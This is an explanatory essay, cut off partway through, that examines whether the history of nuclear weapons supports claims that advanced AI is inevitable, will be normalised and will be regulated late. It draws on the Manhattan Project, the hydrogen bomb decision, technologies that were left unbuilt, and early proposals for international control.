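# The nuclear precedent in debates about AI risk: inevitability, normalisation and late regulation

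## What is the argument, and which facts about nuclear weapons does it rest on?

People arguing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite nuclear weapons more often than any other historical case. In 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that the uranium atom can split. Less than seven years later, the United States had built atomic bombs in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and dropped two on Japanese cities. Treaties and inspections came over the following decades. Nine countries now hold nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945.

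Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and dozens of other things. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, concluded in September 2026 that the nuclear analogy had prevailed over the others. Scholars use it too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. People who make the comparison often predict that AI will follow the same path as the bomb, from discovery to use to late control.

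### The argument in four premises

Few people spell the argument out. Its premises are roughly these:

1. If a technology is feasible and useful, somebody will build it, whatever anyone else decides (the inevitability claim).
2. Once the technology exists, people who thought its danger intolerable come to treat it as ordinary (normalisation).
3. Governments make rules only after the technology has done harm or gone into use (the late-regulation claim).
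4. Advanced AI will go the same way, because it resembles nuclear weapons in whatever made the other premises true of them.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because one technology can illustrate a general rule about technologies but cannot establish it. Someone could accept that a country at war, afraid that Nazi Germany was ahead, was bound to build the bomb, and still doubt that companies in peacetime are bound to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Peggy Noonan argued in an October 2026 column, which Mint carried as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, that no war is forcing AI developers to hurry.

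Each historical claim has a mechanism behind it, and the one behind inevitability is rivalry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told CBS News in September 2026 that a ban would forfeit AI's medical benefits and that authoritarian countries such as China would develop the technology anyway, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet in *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month to speak out, criticised the same pressure. Coxon wrote that companies keep building something they think could kill everyone, partly because they are racing to get there first, as Nautilus reported in *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*.

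The argument about late regulation draws on an older theory, the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects well enough to write good rules, and that by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to manage. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the dilemma to explain Anthropic's record. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it could not tell what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. It therefore backed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, and held off on supporting binding safety rules. Amodei now wants binding rules, and worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

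Normalisation happens when a technology's benefits lead people to accept its risks. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued in October 2026 that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). These harms included hacking and fraud, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼*). A month earlier, he had told the United Nations Security Council that the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, was unacceptable. His October remark is therefore weak evidence for the second premise, because he was willing to tolerate ordinary crime but not catastrophe, and normalisation in the relevant sense would mean coming to accept the risk of catastrophe as well.

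### Who compares AI to the bomb

The comparison is older than today's AI systems. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Altman wrote to Musk the next year proposing a "Manhattan Project" for AI that would recruit about fifty of the most talented people. Both men helped found OpenAI that December.

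Altman is still somewhat fond of the comparison. According to Mint, when a *Vanity Fair* interviewer brought up J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, Altman said he did not want to show "false modesty" but called the invention of AI "a collective effort". He and colleagues at OpenAI have also proposed an international regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also brought up the IAEA when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that Hassabis did not explicitly endorse the comparison.

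People in government prefer to compare AI development to the wartime Manhattan Project. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department looks after the American nuclear stockpile, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks. A commission that advises Congress had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AI in 2024.

Amodei has made the comparison at the greatest length and with the most qualifications. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls humanity's coming passage "both turbulent and inevitable", but rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that AI would reset geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". For regulation, however, he thinks AI is for now most like cars, aeroplanes and drugs, valuable products that can kill many people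 if their makers get them wrong. The most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, become more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and require harsher measures.

When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about Oppenheimer in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he said he identified instead with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Amodei counts Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), in which Szilard is a central figure, among his favourite books, and The Information reports that Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies. Szilard is an ambiguous model, however, because he also wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany could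 be working on one. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret.

### Opposite conclusions from one history

If rules normally come late, and AI develops faster than legislatures act, one natural conclusion is that lawmakers must start early this time. Amodei asks for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts, who would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" apply similar reasoning worldwide.

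Others conclude from the same history that restraint is futile. They argue that if somebody will build the technology regardless, a country that holds back only gives a rival the lead, so the sensible course is to win. Amodei partly shares this view. In the same essay where he asks for safety rules at home, he says democracies should share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The two positions are compatible because the inevitability claim concerns only whether a technology gets built. People who accept it can still disagree about how much rules could change who builds the technology, how quickly and with what precautions.

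Rhodes draws a calmer lesson from the history he wrote. He told The Information that every new technology brings a moral panic (preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the "devil's excrement") and that societies then "slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls". This version of the late-regulation claim assumes that people survive the early mistakes, as they did with coal and the motor car. Amodei worries that they may not with AI, and he puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

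Those who doubt the argument also draw on nuclear history. In 1942 scientists on the American bomb effort wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Mint, opponents of federal AI regulation cite the scare as an example of the exotic fears that accompany every breakthrough. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* instead emphasises that the scientists had grounds for going ahead, because Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others had calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and both sides can use its absence to support their case. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown in September 2026, Chinese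 authorities, the US president and the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia dismissed their concerns as fearmongering.

Some critics reject the claim of inevitability. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that the Manhattan Project showed how much influence, and therefore responsibility, scientists have. AI Frontiers disputes the fourth premise instead, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to governing it.

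These disagreements are possible because inevitability, normalisation and late regulation can each be true or false regardless of the others. If a small group could have stopped the bomb but did not try, the bomb was avoidable, yet legislators who knew nothing of the secret project would still have acted late. Rules might already be in place when a technology that no one could stop arrives. People might still dread a weapon eighty years after governments learned to regulate it, or get used to one that nobody regulates.

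The claims also need different evidence. The inevitability claim needs evidence about what would have happened if particular people had chosen otherwise, because the bomb's existence does not show that it had to be built. The normalisation claim needs evidence of attitudes and habits over time. Whether regulation came late depends on which harm it is measured against. A treaty of the 1960s, for example, came long after Hiroshima but before any nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, which has not happened so far.

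### Fission, fissile material and two kinds of bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission sets off *k* more on average, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power station, and above 1 it grows exponentially. In an idealised case where *k* is 2, about eighty generations would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. Each generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so this would take about a millionth of a second. If the lump of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface, so a bomb needs a minimum quantity,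 called the critical mass.

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain this reaction, and it is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so an enrichment plant needs long chains of machines that exploit this difference to reach the roughly 90 per cent uranium-235 that weapon designers prefer. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. A reactor produces it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and workers must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes require expensive industrial plant, which gives governments something physical to watch and withhold.

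A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb as its trigger. The fission explosion compresses and heats forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and designers can enlarge the explosion by adding more fuel. The first full American test, in 1952, released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Building the hydrogen bomb was a separate decision from building the atomic bomb, so anyone who calls "the bomb" inevitable is making at least two claims. According to Nautilus, Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the atomic bomb, fiercely opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 as a weapon of genocide.

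### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers train one by running enormous quantities of data through a program with billions or more adjustable numbers, and altering the numbers little by little to improve the program's output. Training takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power those chips supply for training models and for running them afterwards.

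Compute matters because of scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. In their usual form, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the error by about the same proportion. Amodei says there is more than a decade of evidence for such laws. If they hold for another year or two, he expects something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

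Compute is also the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. AI Frontiers describes how few companies supply it: Nvidia designs most of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production, relying on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Amodei's testing rule would accordingly apply to models above a threshold of compute. But the comparison holds better for making a frontier model than for stopping its spread, because a finished model is software, which people can copy indefinitely, unlike plutonium.

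### Timeline

- **December 1938:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find in Berlin that neutrons split uranium.
- **August 1939:** Einstein signs Szilard's letter to Roosevelt.
- **December 1942:** Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- **July–August 1945:** The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, then bombs Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.
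- **June 1946:** The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations.
- **August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **November 1952:** The United States tests its first full hydrogen device.
- **July 1957:** The IAEA comes into being.
- **August 1963:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
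- **July 1968:** The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opens for signature.
- **February 2026:** New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expires.

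## Was the atomic bomb bound to be built?

In a strong version of the inevitability claim, which the Cosmos Institute quotes in order to dispute it, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now. In a weaker version, choices affect the timing, but somebody eventually develops the technology. The difference matters for the atomic bomb, which arrived in 1945, in the last months of a world war, when only one country had it. A bomb that arrived in 1955 might have come in peacetime, to several countries at once, and after Stalin's death.

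History offers an unusually good test of whether the atomic bomb was bound to be built. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) calls the wartime efforts to build one something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War worked on a bomb and ran into difficulty at different points.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

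Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, patented it the next year, and gave the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. He did not know of an element that would work. In New York in January 1939, he heard about fission and saw that uranium might work if each splitting nucleus released enough spare neutrons. If it did, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the result secret.

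Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when pressed he put it at 10 per cent. Fermi and Szilard both believed they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely result and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons in an experiment that Szilard paid for with borrowed money, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Both they and Fermi's team found them. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back the papers. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same finding in *Nature*.

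Szilard thought secrecy could still work, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used the physicists' letters and cables to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard's circle proposed that authors send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, a rival American group promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

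Joliot's group refused. They believed in open science, wanted the credit, and needed money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that anyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. An American press release then gave them the false impression that the key result was already public.

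On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks, physicists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart may be too generous in thinking that Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". Ord points out that once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Few laboratories could do the neutron experiment, so French silence would have caused a delay, but German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists were unlikely to overlook its implications for long.

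The affair does support one part of the inevitability claim. When any one group can act alone, the group most optimistic about the consequences decides for everybody, a problem that Ord and others call the unilateralist's curse. Most of the people Szilard approached agreed to wait, but one refusal was enough to defeat the effort.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Szilard, with help from the head of Columbia's physics department, kept Fermi's graphite measurements from being published. Graphite can slow neutrons in a reactor, but German scientists measured it wrongly and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed towards plutonium. By that summer a committee of physicists under Gregory Breit was vetting all American papers on fission, without a government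 order.

How much this mattered is uncertain. Ord notes that Soviet scientists published accurate graphite figures in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Katja Grace examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

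### How Britain persuaded the United States

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the best-known step towards the bomb, may be overrated. Roosevelt received it in October 1939 and set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. The committee promised $6,000 for experiments and then did very little. Szilard later recalled that nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

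Part of the trouble was real scientific doubt. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the account that the American government published in 1945, that the experiments of spring 1940 had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible. Grace concluded that Einstein's letter produced the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. If so, Einstein blamed himself for more than his letter caused.

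The decisive push came from Britain. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out how a practical bomb could be made. A French physicist had estimated that an explosive reaction would need at least 13 tons of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, described separating out the uranium-235 and relying on fast neutrons, a possibility they thought earlier discussions had overlooked. Uranium absorbs slow neutrons more readily, but a slow reaction heats the metal and blows it apart before much of it has split. They calculated that with fast neutrons, a pound or two of uranium-235 might be enough.

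Frisch and Peierls expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which could destroy life across the centre of a big city. They knew of no effective shelter. They argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use one in return, so Britain should start work at once even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. This was an argument for deterrence, made five years before the first atomic bomb was built. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) says their paper had as much impact as Einstein's letter.

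*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that Frisch and Peierls's analysis was fundamentally sound but that their estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although a smaller amount would have worked.

The British government's MAUD Committee took up the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb light enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The committee estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much. The British errors in 1940 and 1941 made the bomb look easier to build than it was, and a government that had known the real cost might have hesitated.

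At first the report had no effect in Washington, because Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence of the University of California about the British results, and the two men lobbied for a serious effort. According to the US Department of Energy, the British scientists influenced Roosevelt and his science advisers. Roosevelt approved an expanded programme in October 1941. The following month a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised the academy's president that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

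The Americans were already doing some work on uranium before Oliphant came. In May 1941, the physicist Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* had recommended six months of intensified work. But Ord finds that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained it.

That gap counts against the view that the bomb was obvious. In the text held by the Nuclear Museum, the MAUD scientists warned that their methods would probably occur to "any capable physicist". Frisch later gave the same reason for not abandoning the idea: some German had very probably thought of it too. Yet the Germans seem never to have considered a fast-neutron bomb. The only other team that certainly worked it out independently was Soviet.

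### What the American commitment cost

Ord dates the major American commitment to the bomb to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of the project and it got top priority for scarce materials. Over the next three years, the project spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

By the end of August 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of US economic output. In June of that year the project employed more than 125,000 people, and around half a million worked on it at some point. Scientific research, including the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, took only 8 per cent of the money. Most of the rest went on plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium.

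For a peacetime government, these figures would have been a huge sum to risk on a weapon that nobody had shown to work, but during the war they equalled nine days of American military spending.

Haste also made the bomb more expensive. Groves's managers did not know which way of making fissile material would work, so they tried several at once and built both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb. They gave up on the centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work using engineering techniques that already existed, and it proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. A country that waited would therefore probably have paid less for a bomb.

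### Germany stopped and the Manhattan Project did not

Germany had a head start. Its War Office set up a secret fission project in 1939, and German scientists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could be used to make a bomb. In April 1942 their test reactor produced more neutrons than the scientists put in, three months before the Americans achieved the same result.

In June 1942 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, discussed nuclear research with Werner Heisenberg and other physicists. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war the German leadership then expected, and the army needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere. Research continued on a small scale, and the physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

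Lack of industry cannot fully explain the decision, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Germany was short of scientists because the Nazis had driven so many out. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 emigrated. Those who remained did not push very hard. Heisenberg realised after the war that he and his colleagues could have used the April result to argue for a much larger programme, but had not done so.

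A ruthless government in a total war considered building the most powerful weapon anyone had imagined, but spent its money on something else. It had no scruples about the bomb, but expected it to come too late. A technology is therefore not bound to be built just because it is feasible and useful. The people who could fund it must also believe that it is, early enough to act.

Germany decided against a full programme about three months before Groves took over the Manhattan Project, so the United States spent nearly all the project's money after its rival had dropped out. The Allies did not know that Germany had done so. Given how much they feared the German project, Ord finds it puzzling that they put so little effort into spying on it before the Normandy landings of June 1944.

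By the end of 1944, captured documents had made it fairly clear that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, learned this from the team's leader, James Chadwick, and resigned. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason, and the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the most common reason others gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

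Work on the atomic bomb continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the money already spent had become a reason in itself to finish the bomb. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

### Were the races real?

Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, came to believe that American experts had twice raced against an opponent who was not racing. The first time was the Manhattan Project, and the second was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. RAND analysts feared a surprise attack that would destroy American bombers on the ground.

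In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and made the world less safe.

On this reading, people built dangerous weapons sooner than they otherwise would have because they believed they were in a race. The cause in both cases was a false belief about the rival, rather than the rivalry that is supposed to make technologies inevitable.

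Ord is less critical of the scientists who raced Germany. He thinks a German bomb was a serious threat given what they knew at the time, "and with hindsight too", because Germany had an early start and enough industry. His view can be reconciled with Ellsberg's, since the Americans judged their rivals' capabilities correctly but were wrong about what they were doing. Germany could have mounted a serious effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles by 1961, but neither did.

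But better intelligence would not always have slowed things down. Ord thinks that accurate news of the German project before 1942 would probably have sped up the American one. If the Germans had known in 1942 how far the Americans meant to go, they would very likely have expanded their own programme instead of cutting it back. Good news also did not stop efforts that were already under way. The Manhattan Project carried on without a German rival, and the United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead.

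### Built eventually, or built by 1945?

The strongest evidence that somebody would have built a bomb is how many countries started work on one. Ord's account allows a rough comparison.

| Country | Official work began | Effort during the war | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1939 | Small until 1942, then over 125,000 workers at the peak | 1945 |
| Britain | 1940 | Ahead on theory in 1941; sent scientists to Los Alamos from 1943 | 1952 |
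| Soviet Union | 1939 | Low priority from 1941; about 50 people in 1943 | 1949 |
| Germany | 1939 | Reactor research, with no self-sustaining reaction | None |
| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | None |

The basic physics was in the journals by the spring of 1939. Uranium was plentiful in low-grade ore, so nobody could have cornered the supply for long. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The world could have stayed free of the bomb only if every capable government had held back indefinitely, even as building one became cheaper.

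But these programmes were not independent of one another, so they should not be counted as separate confirmations. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Its scientists learned about plutonium from American secrets in 1943, and the same espionage corrected a mistake that had led them to think a reactor needed enriched uranium. Hiroshima then removed the greatest uncertainty by proving that a bomb was possible, and Stalin immediately expanded his programme. The Soviet test of 1949 is therefore better evidence of how fast a determined state could follow than of how soon it would have built a bomb alone.

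The case that a bomb was bound to be built by 1945 is much weaker. Only one country had built one by then, and doing so took a world war, a false belief about Germany and several successful attempts at persuasion. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves called British assistance "helpful but not vital", but he also wrote that without active British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

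Ord goes further, arguing that several individuals may each have changed the date of the bomb by a year or more, including Oliphant and Briggs, who failed to pass on the MAUD report. Ord admits that his list favours people whose actions were well recorded. Some of them may also have been replaceable. Without Oliphant, for example, Lawrence might have heard the British results from somebody else a few months later. Even so, the first test came only a month before Japan surrendered, so a delay of a few months in 1941 might have pushed the test past the end of the war.

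The evidence fairly strongly supports the view that the atomic bomb would have been built eventually, but not that it was bound to be built by 1945. Without the wartime project, a first bomb in the 1950s seems plausible, though nobody can check. It is also unclear whether a later bomb would have been better. It might have come after Stalin's death in March 1953, and talks on international control, such as those over the Baruch Plan of 1946, might have gone differently without an American monopoly. But several countries might have built the bomb at about the same time, without the memory of Hiroshima to frighten them.

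### The hydrogen bomb as a second test

The hydrogen bomb is in some ways a better test of inevitability. The United States was at peace when it decided to develop the bomb, and the experts it consulted beforehand had advised against it.

The Soviet test of August 1949 prompted calls for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which scientists called the "Super". That October the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, considered the proposal. All eight members present opposed it.

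Some of their reasons were practical. Nobody had a design that was sure to work, although the committee thought the odds of success within five years were better than even. The Super would probably need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and reactors making tritium could make less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The United States could already retaliate with atomic bombs, even against a country that had the Super.

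The members also objected on moral grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, warned that a weapon with no upper limit on its power could become a weapon of genocide, and hoped that the United States could set some limit on war by renouncing the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

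The commission itself split three to two against the crash programme. Military leaders, influential members of Congress and scientists including Teller and Lawrence supported it, arguing that the Soviet Union might build the weapon whatever America did. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work would go ahead. People in the room recalled that the deciding meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

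Truman did have a choice about the hydrogen bomb, because Fermi and Rabi had suggested an international pledge not to develop it, which nobody put to the Soviet government. The pledge might well have failed. Soviet physicists were already studying fusion weapons, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet Union tested a device that drew part of its energy from fusion in 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

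Truman committed the country to the hydrogen bomb before there was a workable design. Calculations during 1950 showed that Teller's design was hopeless as it stood, and he and Stanislaw Ulam did not find one that looked practical until early 1951. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. At a government hearing on his security clearance in 1954, he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and the 1951 version "technically so sweet" that you could not argue about it. When scientists see something technically sweet, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said that this had also happened with the atomic bomb.

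Oppenheimer made the remark, which people often quote as a confession on behalf of science, while defending himself against charges that included obstructing the hydrogen bomb. He therefore had a reason to stress how readily he had come round. The remark still fits what Rotblat saw at Los Alamos, and it adds a second force to rivalry, which is that a working solution attracts people who had objected to an unpromising one.

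The hydrogen bomb is probably better evidence for the inevitability claim than the atomic bomb. Well-placed people argued against building it, for good reasons and in time, but the first full test came less than three years after Truman's decision to pursue it. By 1968 five countries had the weapon.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Two bombs are a poor sample of technology in general, because a list of only things that somebody built will always make building look inevitable. Grace (2022) tries to correct for this in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, arguing that "the world doesn’t pursue every technology—it barely pursues any".

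Grace points to valuable research that people have slowed or stopped out of caution or on ethical grounds, and to delays with no such motive. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. The American bomb effort of 1939 to 1941 looks similar. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, includes the slow start of wartime nuclear weapons research as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

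AI Impacts is more interested in deliberate restraint. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

One is geoengineering, especially spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth of that. Yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The subject was close to taboo among climate researchers until the editor of a leading journal discussed it openly. The number of papers on it then rose more than twentyfold in two years. A small scientific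 community had held the technology back, and one prestigious member was able to weaken that restraint, much as Joliot had done in 1939.

Restrictions also slowed nuclear power. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation in the United States has raised the cost of building plants tenfold. Fewer plants meant less practice at building them cheaply, so the effects of the early restrictions lasted for decades.

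Neither case matches the bomb very well. Italy lost money when it gave up nuclear power, but that did not leave it vulnerable to France. Much of the benefit of a cooler planet or cleaner air would go to the public, so no single company or government stood to receive all of it, whereas a bomb gives its power to whoever holds it. AI Impacts counts this spread of benefits as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

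Human genetic engineering, another of Grace's examples, is a closer comparison to the bomb, since a country that pursued it might hope to gain on its rivals. Hardly any countries have tried, even without an explicit agreement not to, and China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies there. But the advantage would take a generation to appear, so military leaders don't expect to lose a war soon for lack of it. The closest comparisons are with other weapons, including the bombs that some states decided to do without.

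These cases are evidence against the idea that economic value alone makes a technology unstoppable. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that one of several frightened rivals will build a weapon. France went on building nuclear power stations while Italy banned them, and the inevitability claim requires only one willing builder. AI Impacts sees the same difficulty with AI. It argues that twice as many nuclear plants carry roughly twice the risk, but that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would still be too little.

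## Why did the early plans for international control fail?

Before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a few people tried to get every country able to build one to agree not to. In June 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, offered to give it up on certain conditions. Six months later the talks had effectively failed. This history complicates the claim that regulation comes late, because people proposed rules before the bomb had done any harm, but governments did not adopt them.

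### Warnings before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr, who had reluctantly gone along with Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Manhattan Project. He expected an arms race after the war unless the Allies first agreed on some form of control, so he wanted Britain and America to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was finished. In a later open letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Bohr wrote that he had hoped early consultation would build confidence among the Allies and help them cooperate on other matters.

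Bohr put his case to Churchill in person in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. He followed up with a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), which reported on the American project and warned about its effect on relations between states. He met Roosevelt in August and left thinking he had made an impression.

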